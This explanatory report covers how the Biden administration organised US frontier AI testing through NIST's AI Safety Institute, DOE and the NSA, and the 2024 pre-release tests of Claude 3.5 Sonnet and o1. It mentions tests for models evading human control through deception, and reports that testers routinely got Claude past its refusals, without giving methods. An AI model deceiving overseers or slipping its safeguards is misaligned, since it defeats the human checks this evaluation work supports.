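# The Biden-era design for US frontier AI testing: NIST's AI Safety Institute and its partner agencies

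## What did the 2023 executive order create, and why was testing placed at NIST?

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the Biden administration built a system for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The new US AI Safety Institute (AISI) dealt with AI companies and led the unclassified tests, while other agencies tested for nuclear and cyber risks in classified settings. Biden began this work with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and divided the testing among the agencies a year later in a national security memorandum.

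Officials wanted to know, before a model was released to the public, whether it could help an amateur make a biological or nuclear weapon, break into computer systems, or escape human control. They depended on developers for this, because an unreleased model sits on its developer's own computers and no federal law let an agency demand access to it. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Congress had still enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI. At the first global AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak said that until then "the only people testing the safety of new AI models" had been the companies that made them, TIME reported.

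The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's non-regulatory measurement and standards laboratory. The Department of Energy (DOE) maintains the country's nuclear weapons and runs the national laboratories that design them. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

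### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 tasks assigned to over 50 agencies, on subjects ranging from civil rights to federal hiring. Frontier model testing takes up a few pages of section 4.

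Those pages depend on a new term, "dual-use foundation model." To count as one, a model had to have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning without human labels). It needed at least tens of billions of parameters and had to be useful across many contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Biden gave three examples of such a danger:

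- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, across a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A model that refused every request about nerve agents still counted if it had the underlying ability.

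Section 4.1(a) gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines, in coordination with Energy, Homeland Security and other agencies. NIST had to produce procedures that developers could use for red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or reveal dangerous abilities. The red-teaming guidelines did not have to cover AI components of national security systems. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help to make test environments available. The section told NIST to show companies how to test their own models, but did not tell it to test those models itself. The deadline was 26 July 2024. NIST says that on that day it released Dioptra, free software that measures how far certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance, and draft guidance on misuse risk.

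Section 4.1(b) required DOE to develop a plan for model evaluation tools and testbeds within the same 270 days, and to carry it out as far as the law and its budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to work on "near-term extrapolations" of current systems, which was sensible because a test could be out of date by the next release. DOE also had to develop guardrails against the same threats.

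Section 4.2 of the order made reporting mandatory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct and survey industry for the national defense. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to. Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected training runs from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how they guarded those weights, and how the model performed in red-teaming under NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had run on a shorter list of subjects: biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

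Companies therefore had to report their test results, but they did not have to hand over their models for government testing. Before NIST's guidance existed, a company that had run no biological tests had no biological results to report. Section 4.2 gave officials no right to test an unreleased model or to hold back a release because of a bad result, so AISI would need each company's agreement to get access.

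A company could not know from the definition alone when to start reporting, because nobody can tell whether a model "exhibits" a dangerous ability until someone has tested it. The order therefore used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. It also applied to anyone with a computing cluster in a single data center that had networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

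A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general model threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters fall well short of their maximum; at 40 percent of it, the same run would take about 29 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, and the same cluster at full speed would cross it in under 17 minutes. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) compares the general threshold with the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10^25 operations, which the cluster would reach in about 28 hours at full speed. In September 2024, Commerce wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." Section 4.2 therefore applied early on mainly through its duty to report *planned* training.

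### The reporting rule of 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, Commerce first sent a one-off mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said at Stanford University that the department would use the Defense Production Act in this way. By October, companies had reported their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they owned, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

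A single survey of this field soon becomes outdated, so in September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would e-mail the bureau each quarter if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven more for any follow-up. After reporting, a company would have to keep confirming that it had nothing new until seven quarters had passed without any activity. The proposal also changed the definition of a large cluster, raising the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second and removing the reference to a single data center. It left biological models to a separate survey. The bureau expected the rule to apply to between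 zero and 15 companies and to require a combined 5,000 hours of paperwork a year.

The reporting burden was small, but there was a legal dispute over whether the Defense Production Act could authorize the requirement at all. Section 705 of the Act lets the president collect information needed to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the armed forces would come to depend on frontier models being available, reliable and hard to sabotage. The government could not judge any of that, it said, without knowing who was training the models and what the safety tests had found. The bureau added that the government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the same models to develop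 weapons.

Critics thought this stretched the law. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued that compulsory disclosure had little to do with the Act's traditional uses, boosting production and stockpiling goods. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that the Act exists to secure resources in present crises, whereas Biden was trying to prevent future ones by restricting access. Charlie Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, conceded that the use was new. Earlier surveys under section 705 had each covered one industry at one point in time (the bureau did one on AI in 1994), while this one would run indefinitely. But he found nothing in the Act's text that ruled out a continuing survey. Congress had widened "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure,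 and presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes as far from weapons as California's natural gas supply in 2000–2001.

Bullock's reading fits the text better. The complaint about restricting access also doesn't apply to section 4.2, which only required companies to provide information. The critics' stronger argument is that a permanent reporting system for a new industry should come from Congress, and Bullock himself would have preferred a statute.

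No court had to decide the question, and the companies with standing to sue showed no interest in suing. Anthropic asked to report twice a year and to have more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted the questions standardized and limited to national security. Neither objected to mandatory reporting as such. Bullock expected the bureau to adopt an amended version soon, unless the next administration changed course.

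President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the Congressional Research Service confirmed that June that the reporting duties were no longer in force. The proposed rule appears never to have been finalized or formally withdrawn, and FR Tracker, an unofficial index of federal rulemaking, still lists it as a proposal.

### Building the institute

Section 4.1(a) gives its tasks to the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, and mentions no new institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced AISI in November 2023, while in Britain for the summit, and said it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use." Britain announced its own institute, the UK AISI, a day later.

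Raimondo named AISI's first two leaders on 7 February 2024. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had a background in economic policy rather than computer science. She had worked in banking, in the Obama administration, and at the National Economic Council as a special assistant to Biden. An official told TIME she had been involved in the executive order from the beginning. Elham Tabassi, a NIST veteran, became chief technology officer and took charge of the technical programs. Kelly said her first priority would be "executing the tasks assigned to NIST" in the order, and that she hoped to build AISI into "a long-term asset for the country and the world."

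The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* listed five more appointments in April. The most important for testing was Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had led OpenAI's team for aligning language models with what people want, and was a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He had then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and launched the project that became METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models. At AISI he was to "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models," with a focus on capabilities of national security concern. Between the order and the spring of 2024, the job had changed from writing guidelines for other people's tests to running tests, which went well beyond what section 4.1(a) had asked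 of NIST.

The other four were Adam Russell, a former manager of defense and intelligence research programs, who became chief vision officer; Mara Quintero Campbell, who ran operations; Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, who handled relations with civil society; and Mark Latonero, who came from the White House science office to lead international work. The announcement does not include the number of staff under them.

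By late May AISI had also published a vision paper. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, later summarized its goals in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (2024) as advancing the science of AI safety and developing tests and guidelines to help companies build AI safely. A consortium of about 280 members, including Stanford and Meta, let outside organizations take part in the work.

Congress had not created AISI, so NIST funded it from its existing research budget. Budget slides from NIST (2024) show a modest transfer of $10.0 million for fiscal 2024. In May 2024 Locascio told a House committee that NIST was spending $6 million on the institute.

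### The case for NIST, and the objections

NIST had worked on measurement since Congress founded it as the National Bureau of Standards in 1901, and that work included technologies closely related to frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) traces NIST's work on speech recognition to the 1990s and describes decades of studies of bias in facial recognition. Evaluating a language model for dangerous knowledge is a different task, but the hard part is still designing a test that gives the same result when someone else runs it.

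Companies also trusted NIST. "We've been working with companies for decades," Locascio said, and she called the relationship "pretty seamless." NIST's lack of regulatory power helped, because developers could show it unreleased models knowing that it could not fine them for what it found. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied Congress to fund AISI and make it permanent, which suggests that they did not fear it. NIST also had support in both parties. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, liked that it could serve every part of the government and thought it might be one of the more efficient ways to supply the technical work.

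The most obvious objection to placing testing at NIST was the agency's lack of money. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 percent in the year it had to find $10 million for AISI. Locascio told the House Science Committee in May 2024 that the agency had frozen hiring, cut back on students and postdocs, and scaled back some programs (Taylor 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). Some of its laboratories were in such poor repair that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, thought staff were in danger. The Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's AI work but worried that the new duties would draw attention away from its core programs.

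Locascio replied that NIST would meet every deadline in the executive order, and it delivered the five products she later listed. But FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024) quotes her saying that it would be "very, very tough" to keep up the guidelines, evaluations and research without more money.

At the same hearing Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, complained of "ambiguities in the scope and direction" of AISI. She feared that it would dwell on existential threats and neglect harms people were already suffering. Locascio answered that AISI would concentrate on "safety science" and that all its work would be "science based." This left her concern largely unanswered, since a laboratory can study both discrimination and bioweapons scientifically. Christiano's job description gave a clearer indication of AISI's priorities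 and suggested a focus on national security.

NIST had the industry's trust but no enforcement power. If AISI found something alarming, it could tell the developer and the rest of the government, but it had to persuade them to act. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, partly made up for this because it could compel companies to report, but that power did not amount to a veto. The objection persisted after the order ended. In mid-2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which discusses AISI under its later name, noted that nobody in government or at the companies was legally obliged to listen to it. The article also reports a concern that the Commerce Department may not always put safety first, because its mission is economic growth.

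When Kelly left as director in February 2025, she defended the institute by pointing to its staff. She wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), that "no other group with the technical skill or subject matter expertise" in the US government could match it. She had reason to praise the institute she had led, but Transformer, which is critical of the arrangement, also describes the staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington.

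Despite its technical talent, NIST lacked the classified information needed to judge whether a model's account of a nuclear weapon is accurate, because the government does not keep such information at a civilian standards laboratory. Biden's order had already worked around this problem by giving the nuclear tools to DOE, but it did not specify who would run the classified tests or how the results would reach the one agency that was talking to the companies.

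## Who was to test what under the October 2024 memorandum?

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which named who would run classified tests and set out how their results would reach AISI. Most of the memorandum concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. Section 3.3 divides the testing of frontier models by the type of danger and by whether the testers need classified information.

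| Danger | 2023 order | Unclassified tests, 2024 | Classified tests, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE tools (nuclear and nonproliferation) | DOE | DOE |
| Cyber | NIST benchmarks | AISI | NSA |
| Chemical and biological | DOE tools; NIST benchmarks for biosecurity | AISI | No lead agency; a roadmap and a DOE pilot |
| Autonomy (harmful action without human direction) | No agency by name | AISI | No agency by name |
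| Critical infrastructure and energy security | DOE tools | No agency by name | No agency by name |

Testing remained voluntary for the companies. The evening before the memorandum's release, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' commitments binding. A senior official replied that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was about the government's own commitments, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024). Another official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for AISI. It gave AISI a presidential mandate, which the 2023 order had not, but it could not give AISI new money or power over companies. Section 8 left every agency's existing legal authority unchanged.

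### AISI and the unclassified tests

Section 3.3(c) made AISI the government's primary contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. AISI also had to build "an enduring capability" to lead unclassified pre-deployment tests. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed this more sustained approach in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024). He wrote that the 2023 order had included many one-time reports and initiatives.

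Section 3.3(e) gave AISI 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to measure how far a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

AISI then had to share the results, and any suggested fixes, with the developer, the president's national security adviser and other agencies. The task was "subject to private sector cooperation," so AISI could meet its obligation even if every company refused to cooperate.

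The memorandum defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system with performance near the cutting edge, as measured by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. Unlike the reporting duty in the 2023 order, this definition had no computing threshold, so a model trained with little computing power could qualify if it performed well enough.

AISI also had 180 days to publish guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities and checking whether safeguards work, and to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Withers thought measuring such general abilities was important. Models in 2024 tended to lose track of a goal during long tasks, and he expected that a model without this weakness could be much more useful for hacking and weapons experiments.

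Under section 3.3(c), unclassified tests should also cover privacy, discrimination and free expression "as appropriate." This partly addressed Representative Foushee's complaint that AISI might neglect harms people were already suffering. But the two tests with a deadline had to cover only threats to national security.

Under section 3.3(d), agencies kept the right to test any model they were thinking of buying, even before its public release. AISI had no part in deciding whether a model was suitable for the government's own national security work. If the Army wanted a model to plan supply routes, the Army would judge whether it was reliable enough, while AISI might test what a terrorist could do with the same model.

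### DOE and the nuclear tests

Section 3.3(f) gave DOE 120 days to "seek to develop" rapid, systematic tests of whether models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. DOE was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its branch for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. NNSA had to prepare facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used restricted data, the nuclear weapons information protected by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It also had to set up automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and the technical and legal arrangements for moving a company's model into a government facility quickly and securely.

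DOE had to test a model as the developer supplied it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower subject) or other changes that might make it more capable. Withers explained that high-quality specialist data can greatly improve a model's performance and governments hold much of the data relevant to national security. A test based only on public information could therefore underestimate how useful a model would be to a foreign weapons program. DOE's first evaluation was due within 180 days of the memorandum and no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model "at an appropriate classification level."

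Biden left little room for a dispute between agencies over nuclear risk, because section 3.3(c) explicitly excludes it from AISI's testing. The exclusion does not mention radiological risk, but the Department of Energy understood itself to lead on both and said so the day after the memorandum in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

### The NSA and the cyber tests

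The NSA's AI Security Center was responsible for the agency's tests. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the center on 28 September 2023, a month before Biden's executive order. Clark (2023) reported in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* that it would bring together the agency's existing AI security work and become the focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. Nakasone warned that adversaries had stolen American intellectual property for decades, and would now try to take over American advances in AI and corrupt the way the country used them. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that he placed the center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defense contractors, because he considered AI security "principally a cybersecurity responsibility."

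Nakasone had founded the NSA's AI Security Center to protect AI systems from hackers. Biden gave it 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how much a model could help hackers. The memorandum defines "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage, and "AI safety" as limiting the harm AI can do, including through malicious use. By those definitions, the center's new task was AI safety work. The NSA was still a reasonable choice, because it knows from its own operations what a serious cyberattack requires.

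The largest overlap the memorandum left was in cyber testing. AISI had to test whether models could "aid offensive cyber operations," and the NSA had to test whether they could "accelerate" them. These are nearly the same question, although the NSA could use classified evidence to answer it. Section 3.3 required the NSA to coordinate with AISI but included no procedure for settling disagreements between them.

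Section 3.3(e) let AISI "or another agency" conclude that a model could significantly harm public safety, so a milder result from AISI would not have blocked a warning. For example, AISI might have found that a model could solve only easy public hacking exercises, while the NSA found that it could break into a type of system the NSA could not discuss openly. AISI would still have had to deliver the warning to the company, perhaps without being able to share the evidence.

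The role of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was also uncertain. The law firm Covington listed it with DOE and the NSA as a classified tester, which is a fair reading of section 3.3(c). But the only task for DHS in section 3.3(f) was to continue, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its work on applying AISI's guidance. Section 3.3 also did not name a lead tester for threats to critical infrastructure.

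### Chemical and biological weapons

The memorandum gave AISI the lead on unclassified chemical and biological tests. But it did not cancel DOE's 2023 instructions, so DOE could keep building its own tools for the same threats.

Classified testing was much less developed. DOE, DHS and AISI had 210 days to agree on a roadmap covering which tests to run, how many, and in what order. DOE then had until day 270 to set up a pilot project with the staff and facilities to run the tests. DHS would supply information about threats and help interpret the results.

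Caution was needed partly because this kind of testing can look like weapons research. Checking whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work is similar to trying to make the pathogen. The roadmap had to include safeguards against the tests being misunderstood in this way, and Withers warned that other countries might mistake them for offensive work.

The agencies' roles in chemical and biological testing also overlapped somewhat. DOE described its job as coordinating assessments of these threats "across the U.S. government," but AISI led the unclassified tests and three agencies shared responsibility for the roadmap.

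### How the results were to reach the developer

Any agency that ran or funded safety tests had to send the results to AISI within 30 days of finishing, as far as classification rules allowed. If AISI or another agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending fixes. AISI and DOE would each report to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser.

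An invented model, Tamarack, shows how these steps would fit together if every agency met its deadlines. Its developer plans to release it on 21 April 2025.

1. On 3 March the company gives AISI access. AISI tests Tamarack for cyber, chemical, biological and autonomy risks, using unclassified methods. Had the company refused, nothing in the memorandum could have forced it to take part.
2. On 10 March NNSA receives a copy that it can use in classified tests, which starts DOE's 30 days. DOE tests Tamarack both unmodified and fine-tuned, and finishes its initial evaluation on the last permitted day, 9 April.
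3. The NSA runs its classified cyber tests and finishes on 4 April. The memorandum calls for "rapid" testing but sets no time limit for the NSA to test any one model.
4. Nobody runs classified chemical or biological tests, because the roadmap is not due until May.
5. The NSA must send AISI its results by 4 May, and DOE must do so by 9 May.
6. If the NSA finds that Tamarack could seriously harm public safety, AISI passes on the warning and recommends fixes. The company decides what to do about them.
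7. By 21 July AISI summarizes its findings for the president, along with those that other agencies have shared. It also states whether the model needed fixes, whether they worked, and how good the test methods were. DOE reports separately on the nuclear tests and recommends any corrective action, including steps to stop Tamarack from disclosing restricted data.

The company could therefore release Tamarack on 21 April, 18 days before DOE's results were due at AISI. DOE's two 30-day periods total 60 days, and the first begins only when NNSA has a usable copy. The agencies could share an alarming result at once, but the memorandum did not require them to report before a release.

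The NSA's findings from its model tests would reach the president through AISI's summary or through the general reports on the memorandum that the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit. The NSA did not have to write him a separate report on the tests. Congress was not on the list of recipients. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, pointed this out in Just Security and urged Congress to find out how the executive branch was carrying out the memorandum.

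### The deadlines

Biden had 88 days left in office when he signed the memorandum, and the first testing deadline in section 3.3 was 120 days away.

| Days after signing | Date | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | NSA | Develop classified cyber tests |
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | DOE, through NNSA | Seek to develop nuclear and radiological tests |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AISI | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release |
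| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AISI | Issue guidance for developers; develop or recommend benchmarks |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | DOE | Complete its first evaluation of a frontier model |
| 210 | 22 May 2025 | DOE, DHS and AISI | Write the roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | DOE | Set up the chemical and biological pilot |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | AISI and DOE | Send their first reports to the president |

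All these dates fell after Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. Before the election, McKenzie (2024) wrote in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that much of the work would be up to the next administration. Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, hoped the next administration would "pick up the baton," but thought that changing the habits of so many agencies would take years of pressure from the top.

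### The TRAINS Taskforce

The memorandum did not create a body to coordinate the testing agencies. It set up a group of agencies' chief AI officers, but that group dealt with the government's own use of AI, and its list of founding members did not include the Commerce Department.

AISI filled this gap on 20 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, by forming the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. AISI took the chair. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the other founding members:

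- DOE and ten of its national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River;
- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- DHS, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The taskforce was to cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Section 3.3 had named no lead tester for critical infrastructure. Members would contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

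Some people on the taskforce came from outside nuclear weapons work. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI, according to PNNL (2024). Baweja saw the taskforce as a chance for safety experts to evaluate models before release.

AISI could convene the taskforce's members and propose joint work, but the announcement gave it no authority to order them to run a test. The NSA still answered to the Defense Department, and the laboratories to DOE. The taskforce also could not demand a model from a company or delay a release, so it depended on cooperation from both the agencies and the developers. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about whether AISI would survive, since Trump intended to repeal the executive order behind it.

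### What experts thought of the division

Many early reactions were favorable. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, praised the memorandum and highlighted AISI's role, FedScoop reported. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted AISI's new duties among the memorandum's essential measures in *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. Deeks, despite her concern about Congress, considered the requirement for classified NSA tests valuable. Withers supported the split between classified and unclassified work because unclassified tests have obvious limits for dangers such as nuclear proliferation.

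Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was more critical. In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, he called AISI a natural center for the work but found the roles of AISI and the expert agencies "unclear." That criticism is fair for the cyber tests and DHS's planned role, but much less so for the nuclear tests. He also feared that companies would complain to AISI when another agency stopped using their products. Under section 3.3(d), AISI did not make those purchasing decisions, but as the companies' main contact it might still have had to explain that to them.

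Shea-Blymyer was more concerned that AISI lacked the money and staff for its new work. He counted eight deliverables due within a year for which it was wholly or partly responsible. He wrote that it would need top technical talent and people who knew how to negotiate with other agencies. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), the national security adviser asked Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements and reported strong support from both parties. AISI still depended on NIST's research budget, and section 8 made all the new tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations."

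## What had been tested by January 2025, and what did it show?

Testing had begun well before Biden signed the memorandum. NNSA started testing one of Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risk in April 2024. By the end of that year, AISI had published results from its pre-release tests of two models.

### The agreements that gave AISI access

On 29 August 2024 AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also research how to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

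NIST announced the agreements without publishing their text. In its summary, NIST did not say how long before a release AISI would get a model, how deeply testers could examine it, or whether a company could stop AISI from publishing a result. Outsiders therefore can't check whether either company kept to its terms.

A week earlier, NIST and DOE had finished signing their own agreement. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), the Commerce Department would negotiate with companies for access on behalf of both departments. DOE would lead nuclear and radiological tests, and Commerce would lead unclassified tests for most other dangers. The agreement therefore already set out much of the division of work that Biden ordered in October, but it was not binding on either department and provided no money.

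### Two models tested before release

US AISI and UK AISI ran separate tests on the same two models and helped each other interpret the results. Anthropic released the first, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December, and the findings followed on 18 December. Both developers saw findings before releasing their models. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their time with Claude only as "a limited period of access" and used similar words for o1.

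The institutes tested both models on cyber tasks, biology, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards. For comparison, they ran many of the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and on the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all already public. In December they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison.

AISI's cyber test used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each challenge, the player has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. AISI set up the model as an agent, using software that passed the model's commands to an isolated Linux computer and returned the output so that the model could choose its next step. An attempt succeeded if the model submitted the right flag, and failed if it used 100 messages without doing so. Each model made ten attempts at every challenge.

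The main score, Pass@10, is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Claude solved 13 of the 40, or 32.5 percent. A second score, Pass@1, is the average success rate across all attempts, and Claude's was 26.5 percent. For example, Claude succeeded in four of its ten attempts at skilift, an easy challenge that the fastest human team had solved in five minutes. That counted as one solved challenge under Pass@10 but only 0.4 under Pass@1. Pass@10 is more relevant to a hacker who can keep trying and easily see when an attempt has worked.

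OpenAI's o1 solved 18 challenges, or 45 percent. But neither model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI used 47 hacking challenges, including 32 private ones to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. Experts rated the challenges by skill level, such as "technical non-expert" or "cybersecurity apprentice". A technical non-expert might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and a cybersecurity apprentice has one to three years of professional experience.

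| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: Cybench (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: non-expert cyber tasks (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI: apprentice cyber tasks (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| AISI: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
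| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the machine-learning test, 0 percent meant no improvement on a simple starting model and 100 percent meant matching the best human result.

Most of the gaps in the table are small compared with the uncertainty. The upgraded Claude effectively went through the cyber tests twice, first as the subject and then as a comparison model, and its score on apprentice-level tasks rose from 36 to 46 percent. That increase is larger than its November lead over the next-best model. UK AISI had only 14 tasks at that level in November and 13 in December, so one extra success could move the score by about seven points.

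The result for o1 on Cybench is more convincing. The standard error was about eight points, nearly as large as o1's ten-point lead, but every model faced the same challenges. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of the others solved.

For biology, AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research from LAB-Bench, a public question set. Claude did worse than PhD-level experts at planning DNA cloning, correcting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables, and slightly beat them at analyzing DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. With similar software, o1 came close to the experts on sequences. AISI also rewrote some of the questions to remove the answer choices, and scores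 generally fell.

These questions covered ordinary research skills. AISI did not test what the models knew about biological weapons, and wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risks. UK AISI ran its own biology tests but withheld the results.

The safeguard tests gave a clearer result. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that both institutes could routinely get Claude to answer requests it should have refused, and that researchers had found the same weakness in other AI systems. The institutes published no safeguard test for o1, and the version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release.

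The testers acknowledged that they might have underestimated the models' abilities. They had little time, and they spent far less on each task than paying a person to do it would have cost. The early version of o1 also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. Staff found workarounds, but warned that a better-adapted version might score higher. UK AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. Both reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe to release.

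The tests could show whether a new model was much more capable than those already on sale. Apart from o1's cryptography results, they mostly showed no large improvement. That was somewhat reassuring, provided the existing models were not dangerous.

These scores are now only of historical interest. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

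### How far this met the memorandum's target

Biden signed the October 2024 memorandum two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude. If only tests after the signing count toward AISI's target of two models, AISI had completed one, the test of o1, by the time he left office.

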